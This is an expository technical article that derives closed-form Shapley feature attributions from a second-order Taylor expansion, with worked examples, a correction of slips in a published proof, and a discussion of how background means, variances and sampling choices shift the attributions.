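# Closed-form Shapley attributions for smooth models from a second-order Taylor expansion

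## Shapley attributions and why they rarely have a formula

A Shapley attribution splits one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. Each feature gets a positive or negative number for its share. If a model prices a flat at 300,000 euros and its average prediction is 240,000, the attributions divide the difference of 60,000 among floor area, age, location and the model's other inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed the splitting rule in cooperative game theory in 1953, for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later applied it to predictions, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee called the resulting explanations SHAP, the name most practitioners know.

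The model f has d features, all numeric here, and the explained point x is the input whose prediction f(x) is to be divided among them. A coalition S is a set of features fixed at their values in x, while all other features count as absent. A value function v assigns each coalition the model's expected output v(S) when only the features in S are known. This is f(x) when every feature is known and the model's average output when none are.

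### The rule itself

The attribution of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to each coalition that lacks it:

φ_j = Σ_{S without j} ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here |S| is the number of features in S. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the sum for three features in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*. The weight is 1/3 for what feature 1 adds to the empty coalition, 1/6 each for what it adds to feature 2 alone and to feature 3 alone, and 1/3 for what it adds to features 2 and 3 together.

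The weights come from averaging over the orders in which the d features can be revealed. If the features' values are revealed one at a time in a random order, φ_j is the average change in v when feature j is revealed, taken over all d! orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a counting argument to link this average to the weighted sum. The features before j are exactly those in a particular coalition S in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before j and the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it.

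For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, let the explained point be (3, 2), and let the two features be independent with an average of 1 each. The empty coalition has value 1, feature 1 alone has value 3, feature 2 alone has value 2, and both together have value 6. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the value from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If it comes second, it raises the value from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. Its attribution is the average of these gains, 3. The same calculation gives feature 2 an attribution of 2. The two attributions add up to 5, the total gain from the empty coalition to both features (6 − 1).

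Four properties characterise the rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to f(x) minus the expected output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Unused features: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: for a weighted sum of models, the attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model.

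Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. To see why, take a game that is worth 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero, while players in T are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share, 1/|T|. Subtracting v(∅) from any value function leaves a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the shares in every game. It follows that when a contribution exists only because two features are both present, each gets half of it, which will matter later.

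### What it means for a feature to be absent

The function v is still unspecified. A model needs a value for every feature, so defining v requires choosing values for the absent ones. These values usually come from a sample of ordinary inputs, called the background data, and there are two common ways of drawing from it.

A marginal value function draws the absent features without regard to the values of the known ones:

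v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

In practice this means taking the rows of the background data one by one, overwriting the features in S with the values of the explained point, running the model on each patched row and averaging. A conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose the flat being explained has an area of 200 square metres and the number of rooms is absent. The marginal version fills in room counts from all flats in the sample, including studios, while the conditional version uses only room counts that occur in flats of 200 square metres. If features are independent, knowing one gives no information about another, so the two value functions are equal.

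When features are dependent, the choice between the conditional and marginal versions can change an explanation completely. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) constructed a case with the model f = y² and a second feature x that the model does not use. The conditional version still gave x half of the 22.5 units to be distributed, because x carries information about y. The "unused features" property still holds in the game-theoretic sense, since x changes v, but it no longer means that a feature the model ignores gets zero, as most people would assume. Which version is right is disputed. The popular algorithms KernelSHAP (which fits a regression to coalition values) and TreeSHAP (which works on decision trees) typically compute the marginal version, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). The second-order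 formula also requires the marginal version.

The background data also affect the attributions. In the product example above, suppose feature 2 averages 2 instead of 1. With the same model and explained point, feature 1 now gets 4 and feature 2 gets 0, because feature 2's value of 2 now equals its average.

### The cost of exactness

With d features there are 2^d coalitions, and the formula uses the value of every one. That is about a million values for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Each value is an average over background rows, so explaining one prediction with 20 features and 100 background rows takes about 100 million model runs. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten features, and Sarpong and Commey put it at about 20.

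The usual workaround is to average over a limited number of random orders. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Two runs on the same prediction can also return different attributions and even rank the features differently. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) set out to reduce this instability in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*.

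Some sums with exponentially many terms can still be computed quickly. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is true of Shapley attributions. For discrete, independent features, the easiest setting, it proves that computing the attributions is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from efficiency, since subtracting the sum of the attributions from f(x) gives the expected output. For the other direction, the paper recovers all the attributions by computing the expected output a modest number of times under altered feature probabilities, then solving a system of linear equations.

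So a model has fast exact attributions exactly when it is easy to average. Linear models and decision trees are easy to average, but logistic regression, surprisingly, is not. It passes a weighted sum of the features through a single S-shaped curve and is about the simplest nonlinear model in use. Yet Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing its average probability is #P-hard, even when all inputs are equally likely. This means it is at least as hard as the hardest problems in a standard class of counting problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Neural networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units are also hard to average, because each unit is a logistic regression.

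### Models that do have a formula

The linear model f(x) = β₀ + Σ_i β_i x_i is the case where everything collapses. Let μ_i be the background mean of feature i. Averaging a linear function only requires replacing each absent feature by its mean, so

v(S) = β₀ + Σ_{i in S} β_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} β_i μ_i

Adding feature j to S swaps β_j μ_j for β_j x_j and leaves every other term alone. The gain is β_j (x_j − μ_j) whatever else is in the coalition. The Shapley weights sum to 1, and therefore

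φ_j = β_j (x_j − μ_j)

If a model adds 3,000 euros per square metre and the flat is 20 square metres larger than average, the attribution for floor area is 60,000 euros. The difference x_j − μ_j is the feature's displacement from its background mean, written δ_j, and will appear repeatedly. Aas and colleagues proved this result using the conditional value function, so they had to assume independent features. With the marginal value function, the result holds without that assumption because only the individual feature means enter the calculation.

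Beyond linear models, exact methods exist for models with some structure to exploit, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists many such cases. For tree ensembles, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) rewrites each path through a tree as a logical condition with a simple Shapley formula. The method explained 3 million rows against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. For Gaussian processes (a family of probabilistic regression models) that represent every interaction between features as a separate component, *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) computes exact values in time that grows with the square of d. However, it uses its own value function, which adds up components instead of averaging over absent features. For models that are sums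 of products with one factor per feature, *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) turns the sum over coalitions into a one-dimensional integral that a weighted sum of about d/2 terms evaluates exactly. On a survival model with 396,065 features, it took about five minutes per explanation.

Logistic regression appears again in that last group because its odds are a product of one factor per feature. Exact attributions of the odds can therefore be computed efficiently, but exact attributions of the probability remain #P-hard in general, even though only the output scale differs. None of these methods helps explain the probability itself or the output of a general smooth neural network.

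### Replacing the model by a quadratic

A smooth model does have derivatives. The gradient g is the list of its first partial derivatives at the explained point, so g_j is the slope of the output in feature j. The Hessian H is the d × d table of second partial derivatives. Its diagonal entry H_jj measures how the slope in feature j changes with feature j itself. An off-diagonal entry H_jk measures how that slope changes with feature k, so H_jk is a local measure of interaction. In the product model x₁x₂, the diagonal entries are zero and H₁₂ is 1.

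A second-order Taylor expansion combines these into a quadratic function that matches the model's value, slopes and curvatures at one point. With a single input, take the logistic curve f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) at z = 1. Its value there is 0.731, its slope 0.197 and its second derivative −0.091, and so the expansion is

q(z) = 0.731 + 0.197 (z − 1) − 0.045 (z − 1)²

At z = 0 the true value is 0.5. The straight-line part of the expansion gives 0.534 and the full quadratic gives 0.489, which is closer. At z = −2, three units away, the quadratic gives −0.27, which is no probability at all, where the true value is 0.12. With d features the expansion around the explained point x reads

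q(z) = f(x) + gᵀ(z − x) + ½ (z − x)ᵀ H (z − x)

and this q is the quadratic surrogate.

The expected value of a quadratic depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the features. A quadratic also has no term that involves more than two features, so there are no three-way interactions to divide among them. Van den Broeck and colleagues' list of tractable models already includes a close relative, the factorization machine, which adds products of feature pairs to a linear model. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore replaced f with its quadratic surrogate q, kept the marginal value function, and solved for the Shapley values of q exactly. The result is a short expression in the gradient, the Hessian, the background means and the background covariances, with no sum over coalitions. It is exact for q and approximate for f. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) similarly uses a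 second-order expansion of the value function to derive importance weights for the internal activation maps of image classifiers.

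## Deriving the second-order formula

For the quadratic surrogate q and a marginal value function, the Shapley attribution of feature j is

φ_j = g_j δ_j − ½ δ_j (Hδ)_j − ½ (ΣH)_jj

This is Theorem 1 of Goldwasser and Hooker in matrix notation. Σ is the covariance matrix of the background data, so Σ_jk is the covariance of features j and k, and Σ_jj is the variance σ_j² of feature j. The term (Hδ)_j is the sum of H_jk δ_k over all features k, and (ΣH)_jj is the sum of Σ_jk H_jk over all k. The three parts of the formula, from left to right, are the gradient term, the displacement-curvature term and the variance term. If the features are independent, their covariances are zero and the variance term reduces to −½ σ_j² H_jj.

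The derivation consists of two averages, one of the quadratic over the absent features and one of feature j's gain over the coalitions. A model small enough to check by hand helps to follow it:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂

The explained point is (2, 1), where the prediction is 8. The background data are the four rows (0, −2), (0, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 2), so feature 1 has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature 2 has mean 0 and variance 4. Every combination of values occurs exactly once, so the features are independent. The displacements are δ = (1, 1). At the explained point, the slopes are g₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ = 5 and g₂ = x₁ + 2 = 4, and the second derivatives are H₁₁ = 2, H₁₂ = 1 and H₂₂ = 0. Because f is quadratic, q equals f, and the formula must reproduce the exact attributions of f.

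### Averaging over the absent features

Written out in sums, the surrogate is

q(z) = f(x) + Σ_{k} g_k (z_k − x_k) + ½ Σ_{k, l} H_kl (z_k − x_k)(z_l − x_l)

(A Σ followed by braces is a sum, while Σ_kl is a covariance.) The expansion is around the explained point, so if feature k belongs to the coalition S, then z_k = x_k and every term containing k is zero. Only terms made up entirely of absent features remain.

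Two expected values are now enough. The mean of X_k − x_k is −δ_k. The mean of the product (X_k − x_k)(X_l − x_l), which will be written M_kl, is

M_kl = Σ_kl + δ_k δ_l

A covariance is the average product of two features' deviations from their means. Here the deviations are from the explained point instead, which adds the product of the two displacements. When k and l are the same feature, M_kk = σ_k² + δ_k². Putting both expected values into q gives the value of any coalition:

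v(S) = f(x) − Σ_{k absent} g_k δ_k + ½ Σ_{k, l absent} H_kl M_kl

The derivation doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Two background samples with the same means and covariances give the same v, even if they differ in other ways.

In the example, M₁₁ = 2, M₁₂ = 1 and M₂₂ = 5. With both features absent, the formula gives 8 − (5 + 4) + ½ (2·2 + 2·1·1 + 0·5) = 2. The term for features 1 and 2 together counts twice because the double sum contains both H₁₂ and H₂₁. Running the model on the four background rows gives −4, 4, −4 and 12, which average 2, the same as the formula's result. When only feature 1 is known, the value is 8 − 4 = 4, and when only feature 2 is known, it is 8 − 5 + ½·2·2 = 5. With both known, it is 8.

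### What one feature adds, and how often

When feature j joins S, every term in which j was absent drops out of v. The gain is therefore

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = g_j δ_j − ½ H_jj M_jj − Σ_{k absent, k ≠ j} H_jk M_jk

The first two terms involve only j, so they are the same for every coalition S. The final sum depends on S because it runs over the features still absent after j joins. Its terms have no factor of ½ because H_jk and H_kj are equal and each contributes half.

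The Shapley attribution is the average gain over all orders in which the features can be revealed. Terms that involve only j appear in every gain, so they keep their full weight of 1. The term for a pair (j, k) appears only if k is still absent when j arrives. In a random order that happens half the time, by symmetry, and the other features make no difference to it. The average is

φ_j = g_j δ_j − ½ H_jj M_jj − ½ Σ_{k ≠ j} H_jk M_jk

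Goldwasser and Hooker get the same ½ by adding up the Shapley weights of the coalitions that contain neither j nor k, grouped by size a. The coalitions of size a have total weight (d − a − 1) / (d(d − 1)). As a goes from 0 to d − 2, the numerators run from d − 1 down to 1 and add up to d(d − 1)/2, so the weights sum to ½. With three features, the only such coalitions are the empty one (weight 1/3) and the third feature alone (weight 1/6), and 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

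The two halves in φ_j have different origins. The one in front of H_jj comes from the Taylor expansion, while the one in front of the pair terms comes from the Shapley average. Because they happen to be equal, both kinds of term fit into a single sum over all k:

φ_j = g_j δ_j − ½ Σ_{k} H_jk (Σ_jk + δ_j δ_k)

The δ_j δ_k parts add up to δ_j (Hδ)_j and the covariance parts to (ΣH)_jj, which is the formula at the top.

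For the example, Hδ = (3, 1). Feature 1 gets 5 − ½·1·3 − ½·1·2 = 2.5, and feature 2 gets 4 − ½·1·1 − ½·4·0 = 3.5. Computing the attributions from the coalition values gives the same results. Feature 1 adds 2 when it joins the empty coalition and 3 when it joins feature 2, an average of 2.5. Feature 2 adds 3 when it joins the empty coalition and 4 when it joins feature 1, an average of 3.5.

Efficiency is easy to verify. Summing φ_j over all features gives

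Σ_{j} φ_j = gᵀδ − ½ δᵀHδ − ½ tr(ΣH)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value of the empty coalition, in the same notation, is v(∅) = f(x) − gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + ½ tr(ΣH). The attributions therefore sum to f(x) − v(∅), which is 8 − 2 = 6 in the example. However, v(∅) here is the expected output of q. If f is not quadratic, its own expected output will usually be a different number, and the sum will miss the true target by the difference between the two. That difference is the efficiency gap.

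### The same result from splitting pairwise effects

There is a shorter way to the formula, which also explains why a quadratic is so much easier than a general function. Any value function breaks up into one effect for each group of features. The effect of a single feature is what it adds to the empty coalition, v({j}) − v(∅). The effect of a pair is whatever the two features add together beyond their single effects:

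v({j, k}) − v({j}) − v({k}) + v(∅)

Features in larger groups also share their group's effect equally, as in the argument for the Shapley rule's uniqueness. Game theorists call these group effects Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) write out this division for model explanations in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*.

A general model has 2^d − 1 such effects. The surrogate q has none that involve three or more features, which leaves d single effects and d(d − 1)/2 pair effects, or 210 effects for 20 features instead of about a million. Substituting the formula for v gives

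- single effect of j: g_j δ_j − ½ H_jj M_jj − Σ_{k ≠ j} H_jk M_jk
- effect of the pair (j, k): H_jk M_jk

The single effect subtracts H_jk M_jk for every partner k. Adding back half of each pair effect leaves −½ H_jk M_jk, as before. In the example, the single effects are 4 − 2 = 2 and 5 − 2 = 3, and the pair effect is 8 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Adding half the pair effect to each single effect gives 2.5 and 3.5 again.

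### Whole rows or one feature at a time

The published theorem is ambiguous about how to draw the absent features. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the value function as "sampling each feature from its marginal distribution", and their proof begins by assuming that the features are sampled independently. Taken literally, this means drawing each absent feature independently of every other feature. Two absent features would then have no covariance, and the off-diagonal entries Σ_jk should disappear from the result, but the theorem and every step of its proof include them.

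The covariances belong in the formula if the absent features take their values together from one background row, which preserves any dependence among them. The value function is still marginal because the row is drawn without regard to the values of the known features.

Drawing whole rows and drawing each feature separately can give different averages when the features are correlated. For example, the background data could have eight rows instead of four: (0, −2) three times, (2, 2) three times, and (0, 2) and (2, −2) once each. The means and variances are the same as before, but the covariance is now 1. When both features are absent, drawing whole rows gives an average output of (3·(−4) + 3·12 + 4 − 4)/8 = 3. Drawing each feature separately makes all four combinations equally likely, so the average is still 2. The other coalitions leave at most one feature absent, so both methods give the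 same result for them.

| | Each feature drawn separately | Whole rows |
|---|---|---|
| No feature known | 2 | 3 |
| Feature 1 known | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 2 known | 5 | 5 |
| Both known | 8 | 8 |
| Attributions | (2.5, 3.5) | (2, 3) |

The formula gives both results if Σ matches the sampling method. With the full covariance matrix, the variance term is −½ (1·2 + 1·1) = −1.5 for feature 1 and −½ (1·1 + 4·0) = −0.5 for feature 2, so the attributions are 2 and 3. With the off-diagonal entries set to zero, the variance terms are −1 and 0, and the attributions are 2.5 and 3.5.

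In general, the two ways of drawing give feature j attributions that differ by half the sum of Σ_jk H_jk over all other features k. A pair of features contributes to this difference only if the two are correlated in the background data and interact in the model, so a model without interactions gives the same attributions either way, however strong the correlations.

Whole rows are the usual choice in practice, since the standard calculation patches one background row at a time. Herren and colleagues show that the resulting attributions are the average of those from using each row as the only background. This leads to the formula by another route. With a single background row b there is no variance, and the attribution is

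g_j (x_j − b_j) − ½ Σ_{k} H_jk (x_j − b_j)(x_k − b_k)

Averaging (x_j − b_j)(x_k − b_k) over the rows gives δ_j δ_k + Σ_jk, where Σ_jk is the covariance. If the background is a fixed set of n rows and the calculation uses all of them, this equality is exact when the covariance is computed by dividing by n. Most statistical software divides by n − 1 by default.

So the published formula is correct when the value function draws whole rows, while the accompanying description fits the version with variances only. Goldwasser and Hooker add that the theorem holds whether or not the features are independent. This is true of both versions, because the result depends on how the value function draws the features. A mismatch can still cause errors, particularly in their ControlSHAP method, which uses the formula as a known exact value to correct sampled attributions. If the samples were drawn one way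 and the formula were derived for the other, the correction would introduce a bias.

The same choice arises outside Shapley attributions. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) measure how much a model's error grows when they shuffle a group of features. They shuffle the group's columns jointly to preserve the dependence within the group.

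Whether features are drawn separately or as whole rows also affects what the pair effects mean. Statisticians often break a function into functional ANOVA effects. In this decomposition, an interaction averages to zero over each of its features, so it contains nothing that a single feature could account for. Herren and colleagues point out that Harsanyi dividends have this interpretation only if each feature is averaged over separately. With separate draws, the pair effect for q is H_jk δ_j δ_k, which averages to zero over either feature. With whole rows, it is H_jk (Σ_jk + δ_j δ_k), and the extra constant makes the effect nonzero even when both features are at their means. The equal split between the two features is valid in both cases.

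### Slips in the published proof

The proof in the appendix of Goldwasser and Hooker contains a few errors, none of which affects the theorem. Its expansion of the quadratic term of v(S) omits the factor ½. In the first example, this omission would give the empty coalition a value of 8 − 9 + 6 = 5 instead of 2. The last line of the expansion also keeps only the part for feature j, although the line above it sums over all absent features. The next step, the gain from adding j, is correct and includes both the ½ and the missing pair terms.

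Near the end, the proof has σ_j² + (μ_j − x_j), which is missing a square and should be σ_j² + (μ_j − x_j)². With this error, the bracket for feature 1 in the example would be 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 1 + 1 = 2, and the attribution would be 4.5. The next line of the proof is correct. The missing ½ and the stray line are also in the version that Goldwasser and Hooker published in conference proceedings in 2024.

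### Exact formulas for models with two-way interactions

Other researchers arrived at much the same algebra in 2023 without any Taylor expansion, because they were working with models that have only single-feature and pairwise effects to begin with. In *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023), van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland studied linear regressions that contain a product term for every pair of features. They proved that the exact attribution of one feature takes a number of steps proportional to the number of features. With every feature measured from its mean, their formula is

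φ_j = β_j x_j + ½ Σ_{k ≠ j} β_jk (x_j x_k − E[X_j X_k])

This is the second-order formula for a model without squared terms. The coefficient β_jk of a product is the mixed derivative H_jk, and E[X_j X_k] is the covariance Σ_jk. Apart from notation, the formulas differ only in where they take the slope. After centring, β_j is the model's slope at the feature means, while g_j is its slope at the explained point. In a quadratic, the slope changes by (Hδ)_j between the two points, so β_j = g_j − (Hδ)_j. Substituting this turns one formula into the other.

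Van de Wiel and colleagues also state the sampling assumption more clearly. They assume only that the absent features are independent of the known ones, not that these are independent of each other. This is the whole-row reading, so their formula keeps E[X_j X_k].

Squared terms are easy to add. A term β_jj x_j² involves only feature j, so j gets all of its deviation from the average, β_jj (x_j² − E[X_j²]). By additivity, the original four-row example can be divided up term by term:

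- x₁² gives feature 1 an attribution of 4 − 2 = 2.
- x₁x₂ gives 0.5 to feature 1 and 1.5 to feature 2.
- 2x₂ gives feature 2 an attribution of 2.

The totals are once more 2.5 and 3.5.

The formula is fast enough to evaluate many times. Van de Wiel and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression for cholesterol with 14 features and 85 interaction terms, using 1,000 people from a large Dutch health study. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible coefficients instead of one set, and evaluating the formula across that range gives an uncertainty interval for each attribution. They computed these intervals for 100 other people from the study. Every interval for a feature of random noise included zero, as it should, while most intervals for age did not. If a sampling algorithm had estimated the attributions, the intervals would also include its sampling error.

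Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, dropped the requirement that interactions be products. Their result applies to any model with at most two-way interactions, including models that add up arbitrary curves for single features and arbitrary surfaces for pairs. Take any coalition S without j, and let T be the coalition of all the other features apart from j. Then

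φ_j = ½ [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) + v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

This works in the quadratic case because each feature k other than j is in exactly one of S and T, so the pair term for j and k appears in only one of the two gains. Averaging the two gains gives that term its required weight of ½. Feature j's own terms appear in both gains, so they keep their full weight. We can therefore average two gains instead of all 2^(d−1).

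The simplest choice is to let S be the empty coalition, which makes T the coalition of everything but j. Computing the attributions of all d features then takes 2d + 2 coalition values: one for each feature alone, one for each set that lacks a single feature, and the two extremes v(∅) and f(x). For 20 features, that is 42 values. Herren and colleagues found that the widely used shap library begins its sampling with exactly these coalitions. In a six-feature example, they showed that the 12 coalitions of size one and five are enough to divide all pairwise interactions correctly.

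Random sampling does not automatically benefit from this structure. When Hu and Wang tested a sampling method on a model with ten features and four pairwise products, some of its estimates from 25 samples were far from the true values. Their own formula needs four coalition values per feature and is exact on such a model.

Hu and Wang's method runs the model on patched background rows for each coalition value, but it can handle models with no derivatives and pairwise interactions of any shape. The second-order formula uses derivatives instead and needs no patched rows once the means and covariances are available, but it is exact only for quadratics.

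A quadratic also simplifies the treatment of categorical features. A feature such as ethnicity or month usually enters a model as several yes-or-no columns. Goldwasser and Hooker, like van de Wiel and colleagues, add up the columns' attributions to get one number for the feature. If the model has at most two-way interactions, this sum equals the attribution the feature would get if all its columns were revealed together. Both methods give the categorical feature half of any interaction between one of its columns and another feature, and all of any interaction between two of its own columns. With higher-order interactions, the equality can fail. For a three-way interaction between two columns of one feature and some other feature, adding up the columns' attributions gives the categorical feature two thirds of the effect, whereas revealing the columns together gives it half.

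For logistic regression, van de Wiel and colleagues note that their formula is valid only for the weighted sum inside the S-shaped curve, so its attributions are in log-odds, which few people find easy to interpret. The second-order formula gives attributions in units of probability, because a Taylor expansion can be taken of the probability itself, but those attributions are exact only for the surrogate.

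## How feature means and variances shift the attribution

For a given model and prediction, the gradient g and Hessian H in the second-order formula do not depend on the background sample. If two background samples give different attributions, the difference comes from the feature means μ and the covariance matrix Σ.

### The slope halfway to the mean

The gradient term and the displacement-curvature term both contain δ_j, so they combine into one product:

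g_j δ_j − ½ δ_j (Hδ)_j = δ_j · (g − ½ Hδ)_j

The slopes of a quadratic change at a constant rate along a straight line. They go from g at the explained point x to g − Hδ at the mean μ, so they are g − ½ Hδ at the midpoint (x + μ)/2. The two terms together therefore equal the feature's displacement times the slope of q at the midpoint.

Suppose a flat has 100 square metres and the average flat has 80. At 100 square metres, the price rises by 2,000 euros per square metre, and this slope falls by 20 euros with each additional square metre. The slope is therefore 2,400 euros at the average size and 2,200 euros at the midpoint of 90 square metres. The gradient term alone would attribute 20 · 2,000 = 40,000 euros to floor area, while using the midpoint slope gives 20 · 2,200 = 44,000 euros. The difference of 4,000 euros is the displacement-curvature term.

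In the two-feature example f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂, the explained point is (2, 1) and the mean is (1, 0), so the midpoint is (1.5, 0.5). The slopes there are 2·1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5 for x₁ and 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 for x₂. Both displacements are 1, so each feature gets 3.5 before the variance term. These sum to 7, which equals f(2, 1) − f(1, 0) = 8 − 1. For any quadratic, the attributions before the variance term add up to the difference between the prediction at the explained point and the prediction at the mean.

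Averaging the slope over the whole line from μ to x gives the same number, which is how integrated gradients come in.

### Why the spread of a feature matters

Shapley attributions must add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, which usually differs from the prediction for the average input. In the example, the prediction for the average input is 1, but the average prediction over the four background rows is 2. The variance term corrects for this difference by subtracting 1 from feature 1's attribution, because only feature 1 has a squared term.

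The model f = x² shows this most simply. Its average is E[X²] = μ² + σ², so its single feature must get

φ = x² − μ² − σ²

For f(x) = x², the midpoint slope is x + μ, and multiplying it by the displacement x − μ gives x² − μ². The variance term adds −½ · σ² · 2 = −σ². If the background values are 1 and 3, equally often, then μ = 2 and σ² = 1. An input of 2 has zero displacement, but its attribution is −1 because its prediction of 4 is below the average prediction of 5.

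When the features are independent, a feature at its mean still gets an attribution of −½ σ_j² H_jj, which is negative if the model curves upward in that feature and positive if it curves downward. For the flats, a standard deviation of 30 square metres adds −½ · 900 · (−20) = 9,000 euros to the attribution of floor area, even for a flat of exactly average size. This amount comes from knowing that the size is 80 square metres when it could have been 50 or 110, since the average price of those two flats is 9,000 euros below the price of the 80-square-metre flat.

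A comparison by Herren and colleagues happens to isolate the effect of variance. They computed exact Shapley attributions at the point (1, 1, 1) under several backgrounds, for a model that includes the term 0.125 x₃². Against a single reference with x₃ = 0, feature 3's attribution was 0.12. Against a standard normal background, which also has mean 0 but has variance 1, its attribution was zero, since 0.125 · (1 − 0 − 1) = 0.

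A method that compares the input only with the average input misses the variance term. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that the original DeepSHAP, an algorithm for neural networks, made only this comparison. For a quadratic model, exact attributions against the average input contain the midpoint part but no variance term. The paper recommends computing attributions against each background row and then averaging them, which restores the variance term.

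The variance term also makes the attributions of each feature average to zero over the population. Let s_j be the slope of a quadratic model in feature j at the mean. The slope at the explained point is then g_j = s_j + (Hδ)_j, and the formula becomes

φ_j = s_j δ_j + ½ δ_j (Hδ)_j − ½ (ΣH)_jj

When the explained point varies over the population, the s_j δ_j term averages to zero because the displacements do. If the features are independent, the product of two different features' displacements also averages to zero, while δ_j² averages to σ_j². The middle term therefore averages to ½ σ_j² H_jj, which the variance term cancels. In the example, explaining each of the four background rows in turn gives feature 1 attributions of −1, −3, 1 and 3, which average to zero. Without the variance term they would be 0, −2, 2 and 4, which average to 1, and feature 1's values would seem to raise the model's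 output on average.

With whole-row draws and the full covariance matrix, the cancellation also holds for dependent features. Exact marginal attributions average to zero for every model when the background and the population are the same, because swapping the explained point with a background row reverses the sign of each feature's attribution, and the two comparisons cancel. If the model isn't quadratic, the surrogate changes with the explained point, so its attributions may not average exactly to zero.

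### What happens when the background changes

With the explained point fixed, g and H are fixed as well. The sensitivities to the background are then

- to the feature's own variance: ∂φ_j/∂σ_j² = −½ H_jj
- to another feature's mean: ∂φ_j/∂μ_k = ½ H_jk δ_j, for k ≠ j
- to the feature's own mean: ∂φ_j/∂μ_j = −g_j + H_jj δ_j + ½ Σ_{k ≠ j} H_jk δ_k

Another feature's variance has no effect on feature j's attribution, and another feature's mean matters only if the two features interact in the model and feature j is away from its own mean. The derivative of the attribution with respect to feature j's own mean is minus the model's slope in feature j, evaluated where feature j is at its mean and every other feature is halfway between its actual value and its mean.

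| Background in the two-feature example | φ₁ | φ₂ | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Variance of feature 1 raised from 1 to 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Mean of feature 2 raised from 0 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Raising the variance of feature 1 by 2 lowers its attribution by ½ · 2 · 2 = 2 and does not change feature 2's attribution. If the variance went above 3.5, φ₁ would turn negative, even though the feature's value is above its mean and the model's output rises with the feature all the way from the mean to the explained point. Raising the mean of feature 2 to 1 makes the mean equal to the feature's value. Since its variance term was already zero, feature 2's attribution drops to zero, and feature 1's attribution rises by ½ · 1 · 1 = 0.5 through the interaction.

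A toy model from Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, shows what this can do to an explanation people might act on. A moving company's system recommends hiring an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. With both features coded as 0 or 1, the output is their product, so the second-order formula is exact. The applicant being explained is a man who lifts well. In the background data 90% of applicants are men, 50% are good lifters, and all the good lifters are men. Merrick and Taly list the attributions from several existing methods, and the formula reproduces three of them from the means and the covariance:

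| How the absent features are drawn | Means (male, lifting) | Covariance | Attribution of being male | Attribution of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature separately | 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, and the applicant has both. But with whole rows, being male gets an attribution of 0.05, a ninth of what lifting gets, only because most applicants are male and the feature's displacement is just 0.1. The model never recommends a woman, so an auditor who took the 0.05 to mean that sex hardly matters would be badly wrong.

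### How many background rows are enough

Even when everyone agrees on the population, means estimated from a small sample are noisy. The mean of n random rows has a standard error of σ_j/√n, so in a linear model with coefficient β_j, the attribution β_j (x_j − μ_j) has a standard error of |β_j| σ_j/√n. Across the population, the attributions themselves have a standard deviation of |β_j| σ_j, so the noise is a tenth of the feature's typical attribution with 100 rows and about 3% with 1,000 rows. Even the 3% can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal, and a tenth can easily change the order of two features with similar attributions.

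The documentation of the shap library suggests using 100 random rows as background data. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared this size with larger ones on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, using records of 44,918 hospital admissions. For each of several background sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different samples and explained the same 13,476 held-out admissions with each one. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, compared with the factor of 10 expected from the 1/n rule.

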